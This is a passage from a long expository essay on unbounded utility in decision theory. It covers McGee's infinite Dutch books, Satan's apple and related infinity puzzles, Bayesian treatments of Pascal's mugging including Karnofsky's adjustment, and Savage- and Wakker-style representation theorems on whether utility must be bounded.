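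These figures assume the agent can pay whatever it loses. If its own wealth has the same distribution and it also pays only what it can, the second bet costs about 0.94 instead of 2, which is still more than the expected gain.

The casino might try to get round this by betting on its own wealth, promising large prizes only when it can afford them. Suppose it wants the agent to lose at least c in every case. Its bets must then cancel each gain and take another c. Since owning n + 1 planets is half as likely as owning n, each new gain must be more than twice the accompanying loss. The second gain must therefore exceed 2c, the third 6c, and the nth (2ⁿ − 2)c. Even for a sure loss of a hundredth of a planet, the tenth bet would have to pay more than 10.2 planets when the casino owns ten.

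The theorem implies that no other design can work either if the agent and the casino can pay only what they have and both expect to have a finite amount, because their combined wealth then has a finite expected value and limits every plan's payoff. The protection depends on the agent's beliefs about this wealth. An agent that valued planets in the same way but thought the casino could create any number of them would still accept McGee's bets.

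### Does the argument need a fixed limit on payoffs?

Philosophers also use infinite sets of bets to ask whether a rational agent's probabilities must be countably additive. Probabilities are countably additive if, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

Arntzenius and colleagues give an example in which God picks one of infinitely many planets and the archangel Gabriel thinks each equally likely. Gabriel is certain that God will pick some planet, but he must give each one zero or infinitesimal probability. Satan offers him one bet for each planet. On bet n, Gabriel loses 2 if God picks planet n and gains 1/2ⁿ otherwise. He finds every bet favourable, but if he takes them all, he loses 2 on one and wins less than 1 in total on the others. His payoffs never exceed 2 in size, so a finite envelope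 does not prevent a sure loss. The proof above fails for Gabriel because he gives every finite set of planets zero or infinitesimal probability.

In *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew denied that such a trap shows that Gabriel is irrational, since McGee's bets also exploit agents with countably additive probabilities. In the preprint *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (2026), Lopez-Wild replies that the two sets of bets differ. He gives a version of McGee's bets with larger stakes. The first bet sets a loss of 1 against a gain of 3, the second 4 against 12, and the third 12 against 32. Each bet is worth exactly 1, so the first n are worth n, but all of them together still lose 1.

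Lopez-Wild proposes considering only infinite sets of bets whose partial totals converge in mean. This usually means that the expected size of the gap between Sₙ and S shrinks to zero. With the stakes in the first table, the expected gap is 3 − 1/2ⁿ, which grows towards 3. He argues that, under this restriction, a casino can make a Dutch book against an agent only if the agent's probabilities are not countably additive. Gabriel could avoid his loss by changing his probabilities, but countably additive probabilities do not protect anyone from McGee's bets. Lopez-Wild therefore regards only Gabriel's loss as a sign of irrationality.

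His definition is looser than the usual one because it requires only that the expected values converge, which can happen because large errors in opposite directions cancel. He also claims that bets which converge in mean have payoffs below some fixed limit. The statistician David Freedman assumed such a limit in an earlier theorem, but it is sufficient for convergence in mean, not necessary.

Consider a casino whose nth bet gains n if tails first comes on toss n and loses 1 if tails first comes on toss n + 1. The gains have no upper limit. Each bet is favourable, and the expected values add up to 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. An agent that takes all the bets receives 1 if tails comes on the first toss and n − 1 if it first comes on any later toss n, so the expected value of taking them all is also 1.5. If tails first comes on toss n, no partial total exceeds n in absolute value, so the expected value of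 the envelope is at most 2. By the theorem, these bets converge in mean.

A finite envelope is not necessary either. When the payoffs converge in every state, they converge in mean exactly when they are uniformly integrable, which means that a large enough cutoff makes the tail expectations of all the plans as small as we like at once. In McGee's case, for any cutoff, some plan has a prize above it that contributes nearly 3 to the plan's expectation.

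### Turning down some of the bets

Arntzenius and colleagues defend unbounded utility without limiting what the casino can pay. They don't want to rule out preferences that seem coherent. Their example is a man named Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension is long enough. Only an unbounded utility function can represent these preferences.

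They argue that an agent need not take every bet in an infinite set, even if each is favourable, and illustrate this with a story. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Satan points out that whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra apple. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all.

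With finitely many options, Satan's reasoning would be sound, because some combination would be best and it would have to include every piece that improves any combination. With infinitely many pieces, no combination is best, because Eve can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. She should therefore compare whole selections. Any finite selection, even taking no pieces, is better than taking every piece.

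McGee's bets are similar. The first ten together are worth 1.999 and the first twenty slightly more, so the agent should take some large finite number. Some selections have no expected value. For example, if the agent takes only the odd-numbered bets and we add up the possible payoffs toss by toss, the running total swings forever between about 1.67 and −1.33.

Arntzenius and colleagues therefore reject the principle that someone who finds each bet in a package favourable must also find the whole package favourable. They accept that the principle may hold for finite packages. The dominated convergence theorem extends it to infinite packages with a summable envelope.

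Their answer is harder to accept when the agent decides about one bet at a time. Suppose Eve considers the pieces one after another, spending less and less time on each, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself in advance to take a million pieces and stop, she should. If she can't, and believes that her current choice has no influence on her later ones, she does better to take each piece as it comes up. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she will then rationally bring about her own expulsion. They compare her to a team of advisers in separate rooms, each responsible for one piece. None can affect the others' decisions, so each should recommend taking the piece.

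The binding also has to be perfect. They credit Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve has even a one in ten million chance of lapsing at each later piece, and the lapses are independent, she will almost surely take infinitely many of them.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects their view that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that accepting this view would have surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory. If the casino's wealth is limited, an agent does not need this defence against McGee's bets. The agent turns down bet 2 because it is unfavourable, and needs no plan for the later bets.

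Yudkowsky and Neel Krishnaswami had the same disagreement online. Krishnaswami argued that anyone who uses Solomonoff induction gives positive probability to infinitely many states, and so must either bound their utility or accept Dutch books. Yudkowsky sided with Arntzenius and colleagues. He said that he would take the first 3↑↑↑3 bets and stop, and that the lack of a best plan was no stranger than the lack of a largest integer.

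Krishnaswami replied that choosing by expected utility is reliable only if the expected value of all the bets together equals the sum of their separate expected values. Yudkowsky had complained that even two sets of bets can violate this rule. With the stakes in the first table, the expected values of the odd-numbered bets add up to 5/3 and those of the even-numbered bets add up to 1/3, yet someone who takes both sets loses 1. Krishnaswami answered that this happens when a series converges only conditionally, and that if one could safely split the bets into two sets, no Dutch book of McGee's kind would be possible.

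Krishnaswami was right about what expected utility requires, but an agent can meet that requirement without a bound on utility. Suppose an envelope G covers every finite combination of the bets. In any state, the winning bets add up to at most G and the losing bets to at most G in size, so the absolute payoffs of all the bets add up to at most 2G. If E(G) is finite, the agent can then group and order the bets in any way without changing the expected total.

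### Two tickets and a free lunch

The commenter who proposed summable utility wrote that it removes most problems with unbounded utility, adding in a footnote that they knew of no exception. A comment on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* similarly suggests that most, and perhaps all, of these problems arise because utility is not integrable. Arntzenius and colleagues give several more puzzles that can be used to test this claim.

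In "Two tickets to paradise", lottery ticket A is worth $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on, with probabilities 1/8, 7/32, 21/128, 63/512 and so on. From the second value onwards, each probability is three-quarters of the previous one while the value doubles, so the expected value is infinite. Ticket B is worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that it is worth $2 whenever A is worth $1. For any other value of A, the average value of B is

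3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 8/7

times as much. An agent that values dollars equally will therefore pay a cent to exchange A for B. But the probabilities are symmetrical, so for each value of B above $1, A is on average worth 8/7 times as much. The agent pays another cent to exchange back, and ends up with its original ticket and two cents less.

This cannot happen if the tickets have a finite expected value. Averaging over all the values A might have, the expected value of B would be at least 8/7 that of A. But A and B have the same distribution, so their expected values are equal, and no finite positive number is at least 8/7 of itself. An agent with summable utility must therefore think the exchange is bad for some values of A. For example, if the largest possible prize is $1,024, someone with a $1,024 ticket can only lose by exchanging it.

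Arntzenius and colleagues add a version in which the agent learns the value of A, pays for the exchange, forgets what it learned, then learns the value of B and pays to reverse the exchange. The expected gain is finite at each choice, but the agent still loses two cents. In another version, two friends who share their winnings sit in separate rooms and each learns the value of one ticket. Each has a reason to pay, and together they lose two cents. Both versions need tickets whose expected value was infinite before anyone learned anything, so summability excludes them too.

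Another of their examples creates money from nothing. Infinitely many friends are numbered from 0, and friend n hands n dollars to friend n − 1. Everyone is then a dollar richer. They use the same idea to run McGee's scheme against people with bounded utility. The casino splits each bet into small bets that each risk $1, and offers each small bet to a different person. Bet 2, for example, becomes four bets that each lose $1 or gain $2.25. Everyone faces a favourable bet with small stakes, but the group is certain to lose a dollar.

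A bound on each person's utility does not stop this scheme, because no individual stands to win or lose much. The scheme fails if the total amount of money that could change hands is summable, meaning that it has a finite expected value. The theorem then applies to the group's combined winnings, so bets with positive expected values cannot add up to a sure loss for the group.

### Disasters that come only at infinity

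Other puzzles remain even if utility is summable or bounded. In "Trumped", God offers Donald Trump, newly arrived in Purgatory, a day in Hell followed by two days in Heaven. At the end of that day, God offers him two further days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening. Each deal is an improvement, but if Trump always accepts, he stays in Hell forever. Yudkowsky described a simpler case against bounded utility, in which someone can take $0.50 today or wait for $0.75 tomorrow, $0.875 the day after and so on, but gets nothing if they always wait.

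The table gives each puzzle a bounded utility function. In Eve's case, staying in the Garden is worth 10, the whole apple is worth 1, and each piece is half the size of the one before it.

| Puzzle | Utility of stopping after n steps | Utility of never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Satan's apple | 11 − 1/2ⁿ | 1 |
| Trumped | n/(n + 1) | −1 |
| Endless postponement | 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 0 |

None of these envelopes exceeds 11, so the finite-envelope condition holds. The dominated convergence theorem still doesn't apply, because the payoffs of longer and longer finite plans do not approach the payoff of the infinite plan. With McGee's bets the payoffs do approach it in every state, and only the expected values fail to converge to the infinite plan's expected value. Summability prevents that failure, but it does not prevent the payoff itself from dropping suddenly at infinity. Strictly, these cases do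 not refute the claim that summability removes the problems of unbounded utility, since they also arise with bounded utility. McGee's own bets do refute it if one checks each plan separately instead of checking the envelope.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call such a drop a "discontinuity at infinity". They find that it exposes agents to money pumps (series of trades that each look good but together leave the agent worse off) even when nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. They examine several remedies, including binding, and conclude that if none works, exposure to a money pump does not prove an agent irrational.

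A limit on resources prevents some of these drops. In the puzzle "Rouble trouble", a bank repeatedly offers a customer ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered note he holds. He gains nine roubles with each offer, and the offers speed up so that infinitely many fit into an hour. By the end he has burned every note, because he burns note n at the nth offer. If the bank had only finitely many roubles, the offers would run out and he would keep nine-tenths of the money.

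Krishnaswami suggested discounting later rewards to prevent endless postponement. If each day's delay reduces the value of the money by 10 per cent, taking it today is worth 0.5. Waiting one day is worth 0.675, two days 0.709 and three days 0.683, so the agent waits two days and then takes the money. As the wait gets longer, its value falls towards zero, which is also the value of waiting for ever, so there is no sudden drop between a long wait and an endless one.

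Discounting can also help Trump. If a day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, and each day counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, he does best to accept 20 deals and refuse the next. But discounting does not help Eve, because she makes all her choices within an hour and is expelled as soon as it ends.

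## Can a mugger win by promising more?

Bostrom's mugger wins because Pascal uses the same probability for every promise, although he had earlier found a larger promise harder to believe. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger does not object to that earlier reasoning. The mugger avoids it by naming the sum only after Pascal has stated his probability. But the sum is also evidence, and an agent that follows Bayes' rule has to take it into account.

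### What a promise is worth

Suppose a stranger asks for the agent's wallet and promises N planets in return, each worth one unit of utility. Paying gains N if he delivers and nothing if he doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

expected gain = N × P(he promises N and will deliver) / P(he promises N).

The same formula applies to threats if N is the harm that paying would prevent. The numerator depends on what the agent thinks the world contains, and the denominator depends on how likely the agent thought it was to hear the mugger's words.

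Take the planet distribution, in which the universe has n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and let N be 100. The stranger can't hand over 100 planets unless they exist, so the numerator is at most the tail expectation, the part of the expected number of planets that comes from universes with 100 or more. This is 101/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of hearing a stranger promise 100 planets, the promise is worth at most 1.6 × 10⁻²² planets. Even a wallet worth only a ten-trillionth of a planet is worth at least about 600 million times as much as the promise.

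Doubling the promise to 200 planets weakens the mugger's offer. The tail expectation falls to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵⁸. The agent might also find the larger number more surprising and give the chance of hearing it as one in a trillion, but the promise is then still worth at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ planets. Under this prior, each additional planet halves the chance that the universe is big enough, even though "two hundred" is almost as easy to say as "one hundred".

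This calculation doesn't help with small promises. For ten planets, the tail expectation is about 0.02, and dividing that by one in a million gives more than 20,000 planets, far more than the stranger promised. The agent then has to estimate directly how likely the stranger is to own ten planets and give them away.

Pascal's probability of one in 10 quadrillion was an average over all the sums the mugger might name. Once Pascal hears the sum, the probability should stay the same only if honest magicians and liars are equally likely to name it. That would be odd, because an honest magician, unlike a liar, can promise only what he can deliver.

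### The guarantee is an average

Before the stranger speaks, the agent can work out the expected gain from each thing he might say. If it weights each gain by the chance of hearing that message, the total is the expected gain from accepting whatever he offers. Call this μ. When the prior is summable, μ is finite, and Markov's inequality gives

P(the stranger says something worth at least t) ≤ μ/t.

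For example, if μ is a thousandth of the wallet's value, the agent expects at most one stranger in a thousand to say anything that makes handing over the wallet worthwhile, and at most one in a million to say anything worth a thousand wallets.

The inequality doesn't imply that the agent will refuse every offer. Suppose every stranger promises some whole number of units, the chance of a true promise of N is proportional to N⁻²·², and the chance of a false one is proportional to N⁻¹·⁵. At N = 1, lies are a million times as common as true promises. The prior is summable because N × N⁻²·² = N⁻¹·², and the sum of N⁻¹·² over all N is finite. The average gain μ is about two millionths of a unit. But the ratio of true promises to lies falls only as N⁻⁰·⁷, so the expected gain from a promise of N is about N⁰·³ millionths of a unit, which rises without limit.

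| Promise N | Chance that it is true | Expected gain | Chance of hearing a promise at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | certain |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹³ | 0.001 | 8 in a million |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 | 8 in 10¹¹ |
| 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 8 in 10¹⁶ |

If the wallet is worth one unit, the agent should refuse promises below 10²⁰ and accept larger ones. It believes the stranger less as the promise grows, but its belief doesn't fall fast enough to offset the larger payoff. The expected payoff averaged over all the promises it might hear stays tiny because the agent thinks it will almost never hear one that large.

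More generally, suppose the probability of a true promise of N falls as N⁻ᵃ and that of a lie as N⁻ᵇ, with a larger than b. The expected gain then varies as N¹⁺ᵇ⁻ᵃ, so a bigger promise is worth less only if a is greater than b + 1. Summability requires only that a be greater than 2. The first condition is always stricter, because b must be above 1 for the probabilities of the lies to have a finite sum. The agent is better off if the probability of a lie falls more slowly with N. If it fell as N⁻¹·¹ instead of N⁻¹·⁵, the expected gain would fall slowly as N grew. The average size of the promises would be infinite, but this does no harm because the liars never deliver.

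Bostrom's Pascal is the extreme case. If honest magicians and liars are equally likely to name any given sum, his credence that the mugger will keep his promise stays at 10⁻¹⁶ however large the sum, so his expected gain grows in proportion to it. His prior can still be summable if he thinks large sums are sufficiently unlikely to be named. A summable prior therefore doesn't by itself protect him from a mugger who is free to choose the number.

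### Liars who pick the profitable number

An agent that pays for promises of 10²⁰ units gives liars a reason to name that number, but the lie is profitable only while few of them use it. In the example above, the agent took the promise seriously because it assigned a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻³¹ to hearing exactly that number. If word gets around and one stranger in a thousand names it, true promises are still as rare as before, so the expected gain falls from 1 to about 4 × 10⁻²⁸.

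How many liars does it take to discredit every number at once? If the wallet is worth w, a promise of N is worth no more than the wallet when

P(he promises N) ≥ N × P(he promises N and will deliver)/w.

Adding up the right-hand side over all N gives μ/w, which is finite when the prior is summable. In the example it is about two in a million, so two liars per million strangers would be enough to remove the agent's reason to pay if they spread themselves over the numbers in the right proportions. Nearly every stranger in the example is already lying, but too many of them name small numbers. If they switch to numbers for which the agent pays, the expected gain at those numbers falls to the price of the wallet, and the agent no longer has a reason to pay. They have no reason to push it lower, since they earn nothing by naming a number that the agent always refuses.

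Without summability, the average μ is infinite, and no number of liars is enough to make every promise unprofitable. If every promise were worth at most w, the average would be at most w too, so an infinite average means that for any price, some promise is worth more. Summability therefore determines whether lying can make every promise unprofitable, but doesn't guarantee that lying will.

The agent also has to expect liars to behave this way. An agent that believed the probabilities in the table would pay the first mugger who promised 10²⁰ units. But it would have thought even one such promise extremely unlikely, so it should be suspicious when a second mugger promises the same amount. The obvious explanation is that it was wrong about strangers, and that people who want its money will promise whatever gets them paid.

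Strategic lying is irrelevant to evidence that nobody chose. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the large number comes from research on the long-term future, so the stranger's honesty hardly matters. An agent facing such an argument must judge how far to trust the estimate itself.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which rates charities, wrote *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) with estimates of this kind in mind. He was criticising donors who multiply a few rough guesses together and give to whichever charity gets the highest number. He thought they should first combine each charity's number with what they already know about how much good an action usually does.

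He illustrated this with a website that ranks beers. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88. The score moves further from the average when there is more evidence for an extreme rating.

For the mugging, Karnofsky assumed that the agent's prior for the value of its actions is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mugger's claim is an estimate X with a normally distributed error. The claim is so rough that the true value "could easily be 0 or 2X", so he set the standard deviation of the error at X as well. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

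(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

This value is 1/2 when X is 1, and just under 1/X when X is large. A threat to harm a hundred people should therefore carry less weight than a threat to harm one, and a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people should carry almost none. Karnofsky contrasted this with the common practice of assuming that a claim is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless. That seemingly cautious assumption leaves a value of 0.0001X, which the mugger can make as large as he likes.

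The result depends on both the prior and how the error grows. The second column of the table uses Karnofsky's assumption, and the third keeps his prior but fixes the standard deviation of the error at 10.

| Claim X | Value if the error grows with the claim | Value if the error stays at 10 | Value at a flat 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
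| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 | 100 |

With a fixed error, the adjusted value of a claim X is X/101, so the mugger can win by promising more, even though the normal distribution has very thin tails. The adjusted value falls as the claim grows only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. Assuming this is reasonable for a mugger, since nobody would trust his figure of a million to within ten, but it is less obviously right for a careful estimate of something large.

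GiveWell's follow-up post, *Maximizing Cost-Effectiveness via Critical Inquiry*, extended the model to several independent estimates. If k estimates all equal X and each has an error of X, the variance of their average is X²/k and the adjusted value becomes kX/(X² + k). For a claim of 10, one estimate yields about 0.1, ten yield 0.9 and a hundred yield 5. A mugger can't raise the adjusted value by repeating his claim, because the repetitions come from one source and aren't independent estimates.

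### Objections to the normal curve

In the comments under the first post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates in light of a prior, but said that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution (a bell curve over the logarithm of the value) was right for a mugging. Karnofsky replied that both were more reasonable approximations than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them. Ord gave no reasons there, but one problem is that a mugger who promises N units will deliver either N or nothing, while a normal curve centred on N makes half of N more likely than nothing. With only two possible values, the calculation goes back to the formula for a promise, and the result depends on how quickly true promises become rarer than lies as N grows.

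The longest reply, Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), defended charities that try to prevent human extinction. One such charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid for the work. Kaas argued that Karnofsky's choice of prior had determined the conclusion in advance. Under a normal prior, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is less likely than a value near the mean by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. An estimate whose error is as large as the estimate itself favours the claimed value over zero by a factor of only 1.65, which is too small to make a noticeable difference.

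Kaas proposed a test with a magic coin that always lands heads if the enormous stakes are real and is otherwise fair. Each head doubles the odds that the stakes are real. He thought that dozens of heads in a row would start to change anyone's mind. An agent with the normal prior would need about 72 heads to give a value of ten standard deviations the same weight as zero, and about 7,200 for a value of a hundred standard deviations. Few people would remain unconvinced for that long, so few people really have such a prior.

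Kaas also cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, the odds of a charity being seven standard deviations above the median are one in hundreds of billions, so anyone who assumed that distribution would have almost ruled out charities as effective as these, which do exist.

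Log-normal priors allow such successes, but they also weaken the conclusion. If the logarithm of value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mugger's claim is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, the adjusted value is about 1.28 × √X. A claim of a million is then worth about 1,280. The mugger still gains by promising more, even though this prior is also summable. If the error in the logarithm instead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the claim, the adjusted value eventually falls back to the prior average of 1.65, as Karnofsky would want.

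Kaas also objects that an estimate may be discounted twice for the same reason. If whoever made the estimate has already lowered it because such results are rare, lowering it again makes it too low. This problem matters for a charity's careful estimate but hardly for a mugger's.

Someone with a summable prior can still take large claims seriously. In Kaas's example, the number of lives a charity can save with a million dollars follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and a minimum of 10. One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second figure is a hundred times larger and a thousand times rarer, so evidence about ten times as strong makes up the difference. People often get far stronger evidence than that. If you run into an acquaintance in a foreign country, the prior odds against it being them may be billions to one, and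 a good look at their face is enough to overcome those odds.

In his exchange with critics, Karnofsky said the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X "falls faster than X rises". He expected his main conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that met this condition. In the example where the frequency of true promises of size N falls as N⁻²·², the chance of gaining at least N falls as N⁻¹·². This meets the condition, but larger promises are still worth more. His conclusion also requires large claims to be poor evidence, which they usually are when strangers can easily make them.

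### Refusing as a policy

Another reason to keep the wallet is that paying one mugger invites others. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, applies this to Yudkowsky's version, in which the stranger threatens to kill people. If an agent commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides, blackmailers have no reason to threaten it. But the post points out that Bostrom's mugger makes no threat. He offers a trade that would benefit both sides if he kept his word, so this policy does not cover him.

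Pascal could extend the policy to extravagant offers. Suppose that paying would attract 1,000 more muggers, each of whom takes a wallet worth one happy day. He would lose 1,000 days, ten times the 100 he expects to gain. But if his credence stays at 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger can outweigh that loss by raising his offer from 10¹⁸ days to 10²⁰, which makes the expected gain 10,000 days. The later muggers can take no more than Pascal owns, but the first can promise any number of days.

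Committing to ignore threats has a similar gap. It deters muggers who know about the commitment and care whether they get paid. But suppose the agent gives some fixed probability, however small, to the mugger being someone who would stop if paid but would otherwise carry out his threat, whether or not threats usually work. The mugger can then threaten enough victims to outweigh the benefits of deterrence. Kaas notes that one can always change the story to make game theory irrelevant. For example, the mugger might be about to leave forever, with nobody else watching.

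The Bayesian argument still applies if no one will ever find out what the agent did, because it concerns whether the mugger is telling the truth. An agent with the planet distribution would still refuse to pay for a hundred planets. The policy argument can justify refusing even a mugger whom the agent believes. Someone who is sure that a kidnapper will keep his word may still refuse to pay a ransom, so that there will be fewer kidnappings.

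## Do the axioms of rational choice require a bound on utility?

The examples so far have assumed that each agent has a utility function. Decision theorists usually start instead with an agent's preferences between gambles. They propose axioms, which are conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. They then prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function assigns higher expected utility to whichever gamble the agent prefers. This result is called a representation theorem.

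If every rational agent must satisfy axioms that imply bounded utility, then an agent with unbounded utility is irrational even if its utility function is summable. This holds no matter how quickly the probabilities it assigns to extreme utilities shrink.

### Gambles with finitely many outcomes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known representation theorem in the 1940s. They took probabilities as given and needed three conditions:

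- The agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings are transitive.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical. This is the independence axiom.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. This is the continuity axiom.

The agent's choices then fix the numbers. Suppose we set the utility of no planets at 0 and of ten planets at 10. If the agent is indifferent between ten planets for sure and a 10 per cent chance of a hundred (otherwise none), a hundred planets must have a utility of 100. The theorem allows the smallest chance that the agent would accept in place of the ten planets to shrink towards zero as the prize grows, in which case utility is unbounded. It also allows that chance to level off above zero, which puts a bound on utility. For example,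 if the agent would never give up the ten planets for less than a 2 per cent chance of anything, no outcome has a utility above 500.

But it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes (simple gambles). For other gambles, the three axioms permit odd preferences. Suppose a planet lottery pays n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and so pays two on average. An agent could value simple gambles at the expected number of planets, the lottery at some other number v, and any mixture of a simple gamble and the lottery at the probability-weighted average of their values. This agent satisfies all three axioms whatever v is. If v is 1/2, the agent prefers one planet for certain to a lottery that always pays at least one.

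### Savage's seventh postulate

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, assuming those preferences satisfy seven postulates. He defined an act as any function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive. |
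| P2 | Only the states in which two acts have different outcomes matter to the choice between them. |
| P3 | A better outcome stays better whichever event it depends on, unless the agent gives the event no chance. |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. |
| P6 | If one act is better than another, some division of the states is so fine that changing either act to any given outcome on a single part leaves the ranking as it was. |
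| P7 | An act that is at least as good as every outcome another act might give is at least as good as that other act, and likewise for "at most as good". This also holds given any event. |

The first six postulates produce a probability for every event and a utility function that describes the agent's choices between simple acts. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes. It rules out valuing the planet lottery at half a planet, because every outcome of the lottery is at least as good as one planet.

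Savage's postulates imply that utility is bounded, though he did not foresee this. Wakker recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered it later. Fishburn published the result in 1970, and Savage mentioned it in a footnote to the second edition of his book in 1972. The proof constructs a St. Petersburg game within the theory. The following version uses an agent that values each planet at 1.

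By P6, the agent can divide the states as finely as repeated tosses of a fair coin would, into events E₁, E₂, E₃, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Let G yield 2ⁿ planets if Eₙ happens. G assigns an outcome to every state, so it is an act, and by P1 the agent must rank it against every other act.

Compare G with a shortened version that pays the same on the first n events and two planets on all the rest. G pays at least two planets on those remaining events, so by P7 and P2 it is at least as good as the shortened version. The shortened version is simple and has an expected utility slightly above n. Since n can be as large as we like, G is better than every fixed number of planets, including every prize that G can pay.

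Let G′ be the same as G except that it pays four planets on E₁ instead of two. P2 and P3 imply that G′ is better than G, because it pays more on an event with probability 1/2 and the same on all the others. But G is better than any fixed number of planets, so it is better than every outcome of G′. P7 then implies that G is at least as good as G′. This is a contradiction, so an agent that counts planets cannot satisfy all seven postulates.

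Arrow's construction supplies the prizes for any other utility function without an upper limit. A function without a lower limit leads to the same contradiction, with a list of losses in place of the prizes.

### Why must the agent rank every act?

The contradiction follows from several assumptions, and dropping any one of them would avoid it. Dropping P7 is the simplest repair, but it again allows the agent that values the planet lottery at half a planet. Dropping P2 or P3 would let an agent ignore a 1/2 chance of a gain with no downside.

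Wakker blames the bound on utility on the scope of P1, which requires Savage's agent to rank every function from states to outcomes. The agent must therefore rank the St. Petersburg game simply because it can be described as such a function. Wakker knew of no sensible way to rank all the acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined, and he called completeness over many alternatives "the most questionable condition in decision theory".

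The same assumption appears in other theories that require bounded utility. According to Wakker, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick assumed in 1954 that the agent ranks every distribution over a list of outcomes, and utility in their theory must be bounded. In 1972 Jean-Michel Grandmont assumed that the agent can rank any countable mixture of the gambles it can rank, and he derived the bound from this assumption in one step of his proof.

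The continuity axiom shows why ranking every countable mixture has this effect. Suppose the agent prefers the St. Petersburg game to two planets, and two planets to one. Continuity then requires that for some positive probability p, a p chance of the game, with one planet otherwise, is worse than two planets for sure. But the game is at least as good as a version that stops after n flips, which is worth n planets, so the p chance is worth at least p × n. For every p, some n is greater than 2/p, so the mixture is always better than two planets. The St. Petersburg game therefore violates continuity just as a prize of infinite utility would, although each of its prizes is finite.

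Paul Christiano's proofs in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* also assume preferences over all probability distributions, and he grants that one can plausibly reject this premise.

### Axioms for a shorter list of gambles

Fishburn's 1975 axioms do not require a bound on utility because the agent ranks only a chosen collection of distributions, closed under finite mixing. An agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some utility function that is summable throughout the collection. This summability condition is therefore equivalent to a set of restrictions on preferences.

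Fishburn took probabilities as given. In *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986), Toulet instead followed Savage's approach and allowed unbounded utility by dropping the requirement of a complete ranking of decisions. She tried to keep some acts of infinite expected utility and to say when an agent can compare them. Wakker found that her system lacked a correct formal definition of which acts "may be compared" and did not settle what to do when utility has neither an upper nor a lower bound.

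Wakker's own theorem leaves such acts out. His agent ranks all simple acts, and can also rank any collection of other acts with finite expected utility, as long as it ranks enough capped versions of them too. Wakker states P2, P3 and P6 only for simple acts and adapts P7 to the acts his agent ranks, but all of Savage's postulates still hold in his theory except the requirement to rank every act. One of the two conditions he adds is that every ranked act must be exactly as good as some simple act. This excludes the St. Petersburg game, which is better than every simple act.

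He calls the other condition truncation-continuity. If the agent prefers some act to a simple act, the agent must still prefer it when every outcome above some sufficiently high level is lowered to that level. A matching condition applies to losses.

The planet lottery shows what truncation-continuity adds to P7. P7 prevents the agent from valuing the lottery below two planets, because capped versions of it are worth arbitrarily close to two. But P7 allows a value of three, since no simple gamble is sure to pay at least as much as the lottery. An agent who valued it at three would prefer it to a coin toss between two planets and three, which is worth 2.5. With any cap, the lottery is worth less than two, so the agent would no longer prefer it. Truncation-continuity rules out a preference that disappears under every cap, so two planets is the only permissible value.

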